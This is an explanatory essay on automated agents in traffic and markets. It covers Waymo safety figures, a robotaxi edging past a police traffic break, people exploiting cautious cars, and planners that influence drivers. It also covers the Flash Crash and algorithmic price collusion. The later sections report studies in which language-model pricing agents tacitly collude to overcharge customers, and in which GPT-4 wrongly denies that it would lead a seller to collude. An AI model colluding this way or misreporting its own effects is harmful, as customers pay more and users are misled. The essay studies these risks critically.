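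Those last two figures show why a robotaxi's crash record can look odd even when it is good. Each rear-end collision between human drivers has one car that hits and one that gets hit, so the two rates are about equal. If both human rates are set to 100, Waymo's rate is 9 for hitting another car from behind and 60 for being hit. In nearly seven out of eight of Waymo's rear-end collisions, then, someone else hits the Waymo, even though Waymos are hit from behind less often than human drivers are.

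On city streets, Waymo's cars seem to prevent more collisions than they cause by surprising people, though surprise could still cause some. A car has more control over its own mistakes than over other people's reactions, and the smaller reduction in collisions from behind would fit with some of those drivers having misjudged what the car would do. The estimates also depend on the researchers' judgment about which minor crashes people would report.

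Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 841 crashes. These counts include crashes no matter who was at fault. Waymo chose the method, but the independent study also found a large reduction, using different data on human drivers and a broader class of crashes.

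### The traffic break on Interstate 280

On November 6, 2026, the California Highway Patrol used patrol cars to hold back traffic on Interstate 280 near San Francisco while it cleared debris from the road. According to Potter in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, a driverless Waymo reached the stopped line, edged toward an opening near the patrol cars, and hesitated. Officers closed the gap, and the Waymo returned to the line.

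On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The department's main concern was that Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, which it called "an imminent hazard to public safety," according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026) presents the I-280 incident as the reason for the ban and notes that nobody was hurt. After the ban, Waymo paused freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

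A traffic break depends on drivers all knowing what a patrol car across the lanes means. The Waymo apparently did not respond to the signal, and the people nearby could not reliably guess what it would do next. A human driver edging toward that gap would be impatient or in an emergency, and an officer could wave or shout at them.

This is consistent with the crash statistics. An average weights each situation by how often it occurs, so a car can do very badly in rare situations without changing the total much. Waymo's figures work out to about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.8 for human drivers. Suppose a robotaxi met a situation it could not handle ten times per million miles, and one in a hundred of these ended in an injury. That would add 0.1 injury crashes per million miles, and the overall reduction in injury crashes would shrink only from 82% to 79%. If human drivers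 caused an injury in just one in a thousand such situations, the robotaxi would be ten times as dangerous in those situations but still far safer overall.

The average is the right number for deciding whether robotaxis reduce injuries overall, but it is less useful to officers and repair crews working on freeways, who face a large share of the rare situations. The insurance institute's study also includes no freeway driving, because Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use freeways in the years it covers.

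### Learning a car that keeps changing

There is little evidence so far that people get better at predicting automated agents with experience. Goodall found that the rate at which people rear-ended automated test cars did not appear to have changed since 2015, even as developers improved the cars' software. If drivers were learning to anticipate the cars, one would expect the rate to fall. However, companies may have moved their tests to harder streets, and few drivers met a test car often enough to learn much.

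Even frequent contact helps people predict an agent only if the agent stays the same. A software update can change every car in a fleet within days, whereas the habits of human drivers in a city shift slowly. An improvement can make what people have learned about the agent wrong, as with the updated advice program that Bansal and colleagues tested.

Suppose a driver needs 20 encounters to learn how a fleet merges, and an update changes this behavior every eight weeks. Someone who merges with these cars ten times a week has 80 encounters between updates and spends a quarter of them relearning. With two encounters a week, a driver has only 16 and never finishes learning before the next update. These numbers are invented, and many updates change nothing that other drivers would notice. But hardly anyone would see the fleet handle a rare event like a traffic break 20 times, even if the software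 never changed.

If people respond mainly to what a car looks like, as the findings on appearance suggest, they will expect new software in the same car to drive like the old software. Developers could reduce this problem by keeping the behaviors that other drivers rely on, such as how the car merges or where it stops, and changing them only when safety requires it.

Waymo will probably have to change how its cars behave around construction zones and patrol cars before California lets them back on its freeways. The video of the traffic break had more than 3.3 million views within two weeks, and it may be all that many of those viewers know about how a Waymo behaves on a freeway. They will not be able to tell by looking at a Waymo whether it still drives that way.

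## How people exploit cautious agents, and how agents exploit people

People who learn how an automated car behaves can use that knowledge to stay out of its way or to exploit it. Exploiting another party means gaining at its expense by relying on its usual response. A car that reliably avoids collisions is easy to exploit because anyone who gets in front of it can count on it to stop.

### The crossing game

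Suppose a pedestrian gains 1 by stepping into the road if the approaching car yields, and loses 1,000 if it doesn't. If the car yields with probability p, stepping out is worth an average of

p · 1 − (1 − p) · 1,000

This is positive only if p is above 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. A pedestrian who steps out in front of human drivers who yield 99% of the time loses about 9 on average. If a car always yields, p is 1, and the pedestrian gains every time by stepping out.

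Adam Millard-Ball, an urban planning researcher, applied this kind of reasoning to city streets in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), a summary written when the paper first appeared online, he predicts that pedestrians will cross wherever they like and that cyclists will ride in the middle of the lane. Automated cars could also exploit one another by cutting in, since the other car will brake. Automated cars would become a slow way to travel in dense city centers. Planners could respond by fencing off the sidewalks or by giving pedestrians more of the street.

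Not all of this would be exploitation. Millard-Ball notes that pedestrians today usually give way to cars even when they have the right of way, so a car that stops for them at a crosswalk only gives them what they are already legally entitled to. Someone who walks out against a red light is better described as exploiting the car's caution.

At an indoor trade fair, visitors often ignored the red light at a crossing they shared with an automated shuttle. The light was red for pedestrians for only about an hour in three days, but people crossed on red 65 times in the 208 shuttle crossings that *Empowering Autonomous Shuttles with Next-Generation Infrastructure* (2024) analyzes, and some delayed the shuttle by more than 40 seconds. Most seemed to be testing it on purpose. Trade fair visitors are probably more curious than commuters, and there was no human-driven shuttle for comparison. A survey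 of 493 people in Australia, summarized in *Wait or cross?* (2026), also found that people were more willing to make risky crossings in front of automated cars, but it measured only what they said they would do.

Real robotaxis do not always yield. Ionescu's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (2024) reports that the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymos failing to stop during a week of crossing at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks?* quotes Fowler as saying they stopped about three times in ten. But he could make them stop by darting into the street. The crossing game doesn't distinguish between yielding to someone who is waiting and stopping for someone already in the way, and a bold pedestrian only needs the car to do the latter.

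### Experiments with cooperative AI

People might treat machines worse than they treat other people because they expect machines to be selfish, or because they feel free to take advantage of them. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) distinguished between these explanations in nine online experiments with nearly 2,000 participants recruited in the United States.

In the study's Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player can then share, which gives both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Each point was worth 2 cents. By then, the second player knows that the first has cooperated, so fear of betrayal cannot explain a selfish choice. The AI agents cooperated about as often as people had in the same role.

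*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai et al., 2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared their behavior with that of the 604 Americans from the earlier study. The table shows how often people cooperated.

| Game | US, human partner | US, AI partner | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
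| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | – | – |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | – | – |

The Americans expected AI agents to be about as cooperative as people, but they reciprocated less often with AI agents. In the Trust game, 83% of second players expected an AI agent to cooperate, and 79% expected a person to. In the Stag Hunt, where betraying a cooperative partner also lowers the player's own payoff, the difference between human and AI partners was not statistically significant. This suggests that people were pursuing their own gain rather than trying to beat a machine.

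The follow-up overstates its result when it describes this kind of exploitation as absent in Japan. Japanese second players still cooperated ten percentage points less with AI agents than with people, and the study was too small to rule out a real difference. It does show that the gap was smaller than in the United States. Japanese participants who had exploited an AI agent also reported more guilt than Americans who had, averaging 2.5 compared with 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6.

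These results may exaggerate what would happen on a road, because taking points from a program that cannot spend them arguably hurts nobody. Americans still exploited the AI in repeats of the Trust game in which its winnings went to an institution, but the 2021 paper leaves open how people treat an AI agent that represents a particular person, such as a passenger who is late for work. With a system-optimizing agent, the victims would be even harder to picture than an institution, because the loss is spread over everyone the agent was trying to help.

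### Cutting in

Other drivers can cut into the gap ahead of a wave-smoothing car. Alhuraish and colleagues used Waymo's recordings to measure how people enter such gaps, comparing 706 cut-ins in front of Waymo's cars with 3,172 in front of human drivers nearby.

Cars cutting in left a median gap of 7.58 meters in front of a Waymo, compared with 9.57 meters in front of a human driver, and the difference remained when the cars' speeds were similar. But cut-ins with less than 5 meters to spare were rarer in front of Waymos (9.1%, compared with 14.4% for human drivers).

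Alhuraish and colleagues consider whether drivers deliberately exploit the car's caution or have correctly come to see it as less likely to hit them. They count the larger speed advantage of drivers cutting in on a Waymo as evidence of exploitation, but it suggests the opposite. In 91% of those cut-ins, the driver was going at least as fast as the Waymo, so the gap was not shrinking at that moment, and a driver who is pulling away needs less room.

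The recordings consist of 25,906 clips of 9.1 seconds each, or about 65 hours, which works out to roughly 11 cut-ins an hour. The rate on ordinary trips may differ, because the clips are not a random sample of driving. The figure also can't be compared with the rate for human drivers, because the 3,172 other cut-ins were spread over all the cars near each Waymo.

At that rate, cut-ins would delay the automated car itself very little. If each new car takes up 15 meters of lane, the automated car falls back 165 meters in an hour, a delay of about 17 seconds at 10 meters per second. Even ten times as many cut-ins would delay it by less than three minutes.

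The braking after each cut-in matters more. In the two seconds after a cut-in, Waymo's cars typically slowed by 2.4 kilometers per hour (about 0.7 meters per second), while human drivers slowed by 1.4. If each driver behind multiplies the disturbance by 1.1, as in the earlier ring example, it reaches about 4.5 meters per second after twenty cars, compared with about 1.1 meters per second if each multiplies it by only 1.024. These figures are consistent with Stern and colleagues' concern that each cut-in could start a new wave.

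It is still unclear how much of the smoothing effect would remain on a real highway. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a simulation in which the chance of a cut-in depends on the gap and on the speed of the car ahead, with values fitted to data from Interstate 24. Cars can also leave the lane, which reopens some of the space. This is a better test than simulating a single lane that no cars enter, but the simulated drivers do not learn which cars are easy to cut off.

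*The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (Song, 2026) models drivers who know that automated cars will always brake for them and assume that human drivers never will. These drivers will therefore enter a range of gaps in front of an automated car that they would not enter in front of a person. In the model, road capacity is lowest when about 45% of cars are automated.

The worst point is near the middle partly because human drivers and automated cars are most often next to each other there. If a fraction a of cars is automated and the cars are randomly mixed, the chance that a human driver is next to an automated car in a given position is a(1 − a), which is highest at 50%. At the 2% share of the Nashville test, it is less than a tenth of that maximum. The total harm would therefore be small at first, but each automated car would be surrounded almost entirely by people who could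 exploit it. Real drivers sometimes brake for each other, so Song's assumptions are extreme, and the mechanism is more credible than the 45% figure.

### More assertive cars

The main response to exploitation is to make agents less accommodating. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that Waymo has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive." Chris Ludwick, a Waymo product director, told Bindley that this was necessary for growth in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that cars become disruptive when they are too passive. For example, Waymo's cars now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would.

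Some riders like the change. One San Francisco resident used to avoid taking Waymos downtown after getting stuck behind a double-parked car, but now rides there without hesitation. A pedestrian was less pleased when a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front. Police in San Bruno pulled over a Waymo after it made an illegal U-turn, though Bindley's report doesn't establish that the new settings caused this.

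Waymo also argues that assertive cars blend in better and are more predictable, according to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*. This is plausible where human drivers expect a car to move. For example, if a car waits at a four-way stop after its turn has come, everyone else has to guess when it will go.

Reports from 2026 do not settle whether the change was wise. Maxwell (2026) reports in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* that a CNN investigation found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. In November, a Waymo tried to get past patrol cars on Interstate 280, an incident that Woodard (2026) also covers in *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By*. Neither report links these events to the assertive settings. Serious crashes have stayed rare. Waymo reported 91% fewer than human drivers in Bindley's article,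 and 95% fewer in Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). But crash rates don't measure how often a car pushes ahead of someone who would have gone first before the change.

Assertive driving probably deters some kinds of exploitation of self-driving cars much better than others. It works against double-parked drivers, because the car can go around them, and against drivers who cut in, because following more closely leaves them no room. It works poorly against pedestrians who are willing to dart out, because no company can let its cars hit people. A car that yields less to people at the curb but still stops for anyone in its path delays only the pedestrians who wait.

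If a wave-smoothing car closed its gap, it would also stop helping the traffic behind it. A shorter gap may be enough of a compromise. The Nashville team limited its cars' gaps, and Ji and colleagues estimate that even a short extra gap keeps much of the emissions savings. A car with a shorter gap would smooth traffic somewhat less but leave other drivers much less room to cut in.

### Unpredictability, penalties and disguise

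In theory, a very small threat is enough to stop people from stepping out. If a car failed to yield once in 500 times, the average result of stepping out in the crossing game would fall from +1 to about −1. But small children and people looking at their phones do not make this calculation. If they walked in front of such cars 10,000 times, about 20 would be hit.

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tried a milder version with a real vehicle. As a person and the vehicle approached the same point, the vehicle repeatedly chose between full speed and half speed. It became more likely to slow down as they got closer, but there was always some chance it would not yield. They suggest that the threat doesn't have to be a collision, since people also dislike a vehicle coming too close.

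Twenty-seven people each made 20 crossings. When a pedestrian and the vehicle were in conflict, the pedestrian went first 57% of the time and the vehicle 43%, so the vehicle did not always yield. But the experiment had no always-yielding vehicle for comparison, so it can't show how much the uncertainty helped. The vehicle moved at only 0.2 meters per second, and a passenger could stop it at any time. Three crossings ended in emergency stops, and the pedestrians said afterward that they had been deliberately testing the passenger.

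Penalties can deter people without endangering them. If a person who steps out has a probability q of paying a fine F, the expected fine exceeds a gain of 1 whenever q · F > 1. For someone who saves 20 cents' worth of time and has a one in ten chance of being caught, any fine above $2 is enough.

Enforcement is difficult. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*, an opinion piece, notes that robotaxis already carry cameras but argues that fining pedestrians would require facial recognition, which Western cities are unlikely to accept. Several places, including California and New York City, have recently decriminalized jaywalking. The piece recommends social disapproval instead, such as having a remote operator tell someone over a loudspeaker to move away. Americans reported little guilt in the Trust game, which suggests that disapproval could be slow to work, although a visible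 passenger might help. Drivers who cut in dangerously are easier to fine than pedestrians because their cars have license plates.

An agent could also hide that it is automated. Millard-Ball's prediction depends on pedestrians recognizing automated cars, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* notes. If human drivers yield 99% of the time and unmarked automated cars always do, stepping out isn't worth the risk until about 90% of cars are automated. Until then, pedestrians hold back because they can't tell automated cars from those with less reliable human drivers. Labeling automated cars may encourage people to step out. In *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), slightly more people crossed in front of non-yielding cars if the cars displayed a flashing "automated vehicle" icon.

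That last result shows that labeling machines can be dangerous, but hiding what they are, as with bots that pose as people, deceives people who never agreed to it. Karpus and colleagues add that people who can't tell humans from machines might start to exploit humans more too.

Modest penalties and firm but consistent driving seem the most promising of these responses, because they can discourage exploitation without threatening injury or relying on people to misunderstand what the agent is.

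### Cars that plan around human reactions

Automated agents can also take advantage of people. A cautious car predicts what a driver will do and plans to stay out of the way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for autonomous cars that leverage effects on human actions*, instead had the car consider how its own movements would change the driver's behavior. It chooses the plan a that maximizes

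R(a, h(a))

where h(a) is the driver's expected reaction to the plan and R measures how well the combined result serves the car's goal. To predict h(a), the researchers inferred from examples of human driving what drivers want, and assumed that a driver would respond in the way that best achieved it.

The planner produced maneuvers that nobody had programmed. It edged in front of a driver to make them slow down, and at an intersection it backed up slightly so that the other driver would go first. A planner that chooses routes by predicting how drivers will respond has the same structure, but this car acts on one particular driver.

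Edging in reverses the roles in the crossing game, because the car now gains by relying on the driver's caution. It also takes on the pedestrian's risk that the other side won't stop. If one driver in a thousand isn't looking, a fleet that edges in 10,000 times a day will meet about ten drivers a day who don't brake. The car therefore has to be ready to give up the maneuver, and a driver who learns this can refuse to let it in.

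Later work applies the same idea to benefit others. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) uses it to fit more cars on a road. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) simulates a car that first tests how fast the driver behind wants to go. If the driver wants to go fast, the car moves alongside a wide gap in the next lane and brakes, and the blocked driver changes lanes.

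### When influence becomes manipulation

Every car influences the cars around it, so influence alone isn't objectionable. A more useful test is whether the maneuver would still work if the other driver knew its purpose. Backing up at an intersection would still work, because the other driver would correctly understand that the car is letting them go first. Holding a steady speed to smooth out stop-and-go traffic would also still work.

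In the braking maneuver, the driver behind probably assumes that the car ahead is slowing for traffic. Some drivers would stay in their lane if they knew that it was slowing only to make them move. A maneuver that depends on a false belief like this is manipulation, even if the driver ends up in a faster lane.

Edging in passes the test only because a driver who understands it perfectly will still brake to avoid a crash. This is closer to coercion than to manipulation, and it needs a different defense.

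A benefit to the whole system can sometimes justify coercion. When the California Highway Patrol holds back traffic to clear debris, it forces many people to slow down, but it acts openly and under public authority, and drivers can complain afterward. An automated car that slows people down for the common good usually has none of these safeguards. An operator optimizing for its own fleet could also use the same maneuver to clear the road for its customers, and the driver behind would have no way to tell which purpose it served.

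Operators could publish the maneuvers their cars use to influence people and ask regulators to approve them. This would also help people who want to exploit the cars, but it would rule out tactics that work only in secret. Those tactics are also a safety risk, because a driver who finds out that some cars brake just to move people along has a reason to doubt their brake lights, even when there is a stopped truck ahead.

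## What carries over to markets

Software already trades futures and sets gasoline prices, and it is starting to shop on people's behalf. Whether the traffic findings apply to this software depends on how many of five features of roads markets share. Travelers measure success the same way, have few possible actions, affect mainly the people near them, cannot easily leave and usually have time to react. Markets lack several of these features, but which ones varies from market to market.

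| Condition | Roads | Futures trading | Gas stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared measure of success | Minutes | Money, but one side's gain is often the other's loss | Same as futures |
| Few possible actions | Speed, lane, route | Price, quantity, timing, canceling | A price for each fuel |
| Effects mainly on neighbors | Yes for waves, less so for routes | No, everyone sees the same price | Mostly |
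| Hard to leave | Yes, until the next exit | No | Yes, in the short run |
| Time for people to react | Usually | Not in the fastest moments | Yes |

The gas station market is fairly similar to road traffic. Stations often change their prices several times a day (Harrington, 2024), but a person can still keep up with the changes.

The measure of success is a problem in every market. If a buyer values a meal at V, and it costs C to make and sells for P, the buyer gains V − P and the seller gains P − C. Their combined gain is V − C, which doesn't depend on the price. To a system-optimizing agent that weighed both sides equally, the price would matter only if it stopped a worthwhile sale. Few people would want such an agent to bargain for them. For the price to matter more generally, somebody would have to decide whose money counts for more.

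### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices and index futures plunged and recovered in a little over half an hour. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, analyzed every trade that day in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. They also quote the joint report of the two US market regulators, which gives most of this sequence (in Eastern time):

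- **2:32.** In an already nervous market, a mutual fund group started an automated program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. The program aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
- **The next few minutes.** Fast automated traders and longer-term investors bought the contracts. So did arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. They sold shares at the same time, which passed the selling on to the stock market.
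- **2:41 to 2:44.** The fast traders were now selling too, and the E-mini fell by about 3%, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.
- **2:45:13 to 2:45:27.** Fast traders bought and resold contracts among themselves. They traded more than 27,000, about half of all volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings.
- **2:45:28.** Offers to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level that morning. The E-mini reached its low of 1,056 points, as CME Group, which runs the exchange, reports. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds.
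- **2:45:33.** Trading resumed, and the E-mini soon began to recover.
- **3:08.** The E-mini was nearly back to its earlier level, and most shares had recovered.

Individual shares moved more sharply than the index. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

Only 16 of the more than 15,000 accounts trading the E-mini that week met Kirilenko and colleagues' definition of a high-frequency trader, but they had accounted for 34% of volume over the previous three days. The "automated share" therefore needs a different definition in markets than on highways, where 2% of the cars make up 2% of the traffic.

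These accounts traded heavily but could absorb little. Their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, and those of slower intermediaries stayed at or below 1,500. The fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes, or roughly 2,700 a minute. At that pace, it would have filled both groups' capacity in about two minutes.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between the fast traders' holdings and prices stayed about the same during the fall as on the three days before. The traders kept their holdings small, as usual, which shortly before the pause meant selling about 2,000 contracts into a collapsing market. Someone who had studied them on those three days could have predicted this, but the prediction would not have made the market safer. The analysis does not prove that the fast traders caused the further fall, because holdings and prices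 influence each other, and the data cover completed trades but not canceled orders.

### How selling can feed on itself

The fund's program sold more when trading was heavy, so it could amplify its own selling much as drivers amplify a traffic wave.

Suppose each contract the program sold changed hands m times within a minute. Selling x contracts would then add m·x to that minute's volume, and the program would sell 9% of that, or 0.09·m·x, in the next minute. The selling would grow whenever m was above 1/0.09, or about 11. A wobble in traffic has the same kind of threshold. In the worst 15 seconds, fast traders traded about 135 contracts for each one they added to their holdings. That figure isn't m, since some of the trading had nothing to do with the fund, but it suggests that m could have been above 11.

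The selling program wrongly treated trading volume as a measure of the market's ability to absorb a large sale. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* lists this among the regulators' lessons, along with the finding that interacting algorithms can quickly exhaust that ability.

The program's share of the blame is less certain. WatersTechnology reports that it finished within 20 minutes. If so, it sold its last 40,000 contracts by about 2:52, faster than the first 35,000 and mostly while prices were recovering. Its selling alone cannot have been enough to cause a crash, so the number of willing buyers must have mattered too. Analysts also disagree about how the program sold. One market-data firm argued that it never sold directly to traders with standing offers to buy, while an academic study found that half its orders were to sell at whatever price was available.

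### Why traders make a crash worse by leaving

Drivers who leave a jammed road make more room for the others, but traders who leave a falling market remove some potential buyers. FOW describes how some trading firms reacted to the fall by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, while others withdrew or stopped bidding. Each had good reason to, since prices were moving too fast to trust, but together they took away most of the support the market had that morning. The comparison with a traffic wave fails here because a wave-smoothing car can count on the drivers behind it to keep following, while a trader in a falling market can't count on others to keep trading.

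A smoothing agent in a market also has no line of traders behind it to calm. The RAV4 in Nashville could calm the cars behind it because each driver responded mainly to the car ahead, but traders all see a new price almost at once, and arbitrageurs carry it into other markets. Route choice is a better comparison, because one crowded road changes the choices of drivers all over a city. However, most of a market's liquidity can disappear while people are trading, and route choice has no equivalent.

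People also had much less time to act than drivers do. The most intense trading lasted about 15 seconds. In that time, a driver can see brake lights and slow down, but a fund manager could hardly have worked out why the price was falling.

### What could play the part of a smoothing car

A market maker is a firm that offers both to buy and to sell. It can use its holdings much as a smoothing car uses the gap ahead of it, buying when sellers rush in and selling when buyers return. Exchanges can require some firms to keep doing this, as a road authority might require certain cars to smooth traffic.

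The US stock markets had such obligations and the E-mini did not, yet the most extreme prices that day were in shares and funds. The comparison is rough, because the stock market was also more fragmented and selling spread to it from the futures market. But it shows that the obligations were not enough. Some funds even traded at stub quotes, which are placeholder prices so far from the market that nobody expects to trade at them. An obligation to quote a price does little good unless the price has to be reasonable.

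An effective obligation would also be expensive. During the fall, longer-term sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than longer-term buyers bought, almost six times as many as the intermediaries ever held at once. At the day's low, these contracts were worth about $1.8 billion, and a further 3% fall would have cost whoever held them about $54 million. A car that smooths traffic, by contrast, usually delays its owner by a few seconds. Kirilenko and colleagues cite theoretical work predicting that market makers will choose to hold too little to absorb a large rush of selling, because being constantly ready to buy is costly.

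A market maker also has to know which price to defend. On the Arizona ring, an observer could find the correct speed. In a falling market, the price may be dropping because of a temporary rush of sales or because the shares are worth less. A firm that kept buying on May 6 would have been right, but if bad news had caused the fall, it would have delayed a necessary correction and lost a lot of money.

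A trading halt avoids this problem because it does not require anyone to know the right price. The E-mini's halt began automatically when a chain of pending orders was about to move the price more than 6 index points, about 0.6%. For five seconds, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. An auction then set a single price at which trading restarted. The halt resembles a police traffic break more than a smoothing car because it stops everyone at once.

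The timing is the best evidence that the halt helped. The E-mini had been falling steeply for minutes and stopped falling in the second that the halt began. But a halt that starts only when prices are extreme will often come near the bottom, so some recovery would be likely even if the halt did nothing. We can't tell from one event which explanation is right, and comparing similar falls just above and just below a halt's threshold would be much more informative. The halt also didn't protect other markets, since many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had stopped.

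### Software that learns to keep prices high

Pricing algorithms raise a different concern, which is that automated agents may get along too well with one another. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, placed simple learning programs in a simulated market, usually with two sellers. Each program kept a table with an estimate, Q, of how much profit each price would eventually bring after each recent pattern of prices. After every round, it updated one entry:

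new Q = (1 − α) · old Q + α · (profit now + δ · best Q in the next situation)

Here α is how quickly the program learns and δ is how much it values future profit. The programs could not communicate and nobody instructed them to cooperate, yet they settled on prices well above the competitive level, though usually somewhat below the monopoly price. If one seller cut its price, the other charged low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to the old level. This punishment shows that the programs had not simply failed to learn that they could win customers by charging less.

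Learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds. Even 100,000 rounds would take 274 years at one price change a day, or about ten weeks at one a minute. The programs began raising prices much earlier, but the slow learning made it unclear whether the result mattered outside a simulation.

German gas stations provide the best evidence that it might. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studies them after pricing software became widely available in 2017. The stations did not announce when they adopted the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how each one set prices. Stations that chose the software might have differed from the others anyway, so the researchers used adoption decisions by the brands' headquarters to predict adoption by individual stations.

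In an earlier working paper on the same market, Assad reports that adoption raised profit margins by 9%, but only for stations with competitors nearby. If the software merely helped owners find better prices, stations without competitors should have benefited too. In markets with two stations, margins did not change when one adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did. A single smoothing car can help the traffic around it, but here the harm appeared only once both stations had automated, so a regulator who tested the software at one station would have missed it.

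### Language models that avoid price wars

Language models can do the same thing without a long training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. They had instructions to maximize long-term profit, with no suggestion to cooperate and no mention that the competitor was also software. Prices still rose well above the competitive level.

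Small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices, which were lower when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. To find out why the models kept prices high, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced a model's notes to itself with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices, so concern about price wars was at least part of the cause.

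A rerun in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a more capable model, still produced an average price of 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. Customers therefore paid about 22% more than they would have under competition.

GPT-4 answered no when the researchers asked whether it would lead a seller to collude. An honest seller could ask the same question, believe the answer and still end up overcharging customers. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, told companies in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

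### When every seller uses the same model

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested whether high prices depend on sellers being alike. The reason they might is easiest to see in a simple version of the game. Suppose each seller earns c per round while prices are high, d in the round when it undercuts the other, and n per round once both have gone back to competing. If next round's profit is worth δ times this round's, keeping prices high pays only if

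δ ≥ (d − c) / (d − n)

With profits of c = 10, d = 15 and n = 6, δ must be at least 5/9, or about 0.56. A seller that cares less than this about the future will undercut, and a patient competitor who expects that has little reason to keep prices high.

The experiments with language models mostly fit this reasoning.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
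| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| A language model and a simple learning program that keeps adapting | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

"Fragile" seems too strong a word for some of these results, since a price 7% or 10% above the competitive level is still a bad deal for customers. Diversity also didn't always help. When a larger model faced a smaller one, the smaller followed the larger's lead and prices stayed high. Keppo and colleagues also found that the models responded to explicit instructions not to collude, so the agents' design matters as well as their variety.

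Regulators have begun to worry about automated agents that act together. Keppo and colleagues quote a Justice Department official's warning about "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement." Fish and colleagues report that Gary Gensler, as head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, raised a similar concern that trading algorithms could learn to cooperate at other investors' expense. Collusion and simultaneous withdrawal from a market call for somewhat different remedies. A rule that made collusion harder by keeping pricing systems different would not stop different trading systems from all withdrawing at once.

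### The seller nobody has tested

The sellers in these experiments are self-interested. They cooperate with each other because it is profitable, and this leaves customers worse off, much as a fleet that serves only its own passengers can leave other drivers worse off. The results are evidence about what happens when many owners automate the pursuit of profit, but they are not direct evidence about system-optimizing agents.

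The demand formula in Fish and colleagues' market implies that if one of the two sellers charged only its cost of 1.00, the other's most profitable price in a single round would be about 1.32, which is 10% below the ordinary competitive price. As in Pigou's example, one unselfish participant would improve the outcome for others whose aims had not changed.

But the other seller would lose about 70% of its competitive profit and might go out of business. If it did, the generous seller would have the market to itself, and customers would depend on its owner never changing the settings. Routing models don't need to include this danger, because drivers who lose time to a helpful car stay on the road. A market experiment would have to allow sellers to leave.

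### Agents that shop for people

AI agents may soon act for both buyers and sellers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a simulated market built at Microsoft. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers looked for restaurants or contractors among 300 businesses, each with its own agent. A customer might want a particular dish and outdoor seating. The customer's agent could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay. If the business met every requirement, the agent's score was the order's value to the customer minus the price. Otherwise, the score was a loss equal to the full price.

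When the search tool supplied the three best matches, some agents came close to the best possible result for customers. With ordinary keyword search they did worse, though the stronger models still did better than simply choosing the cheapest business with the right menu. Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

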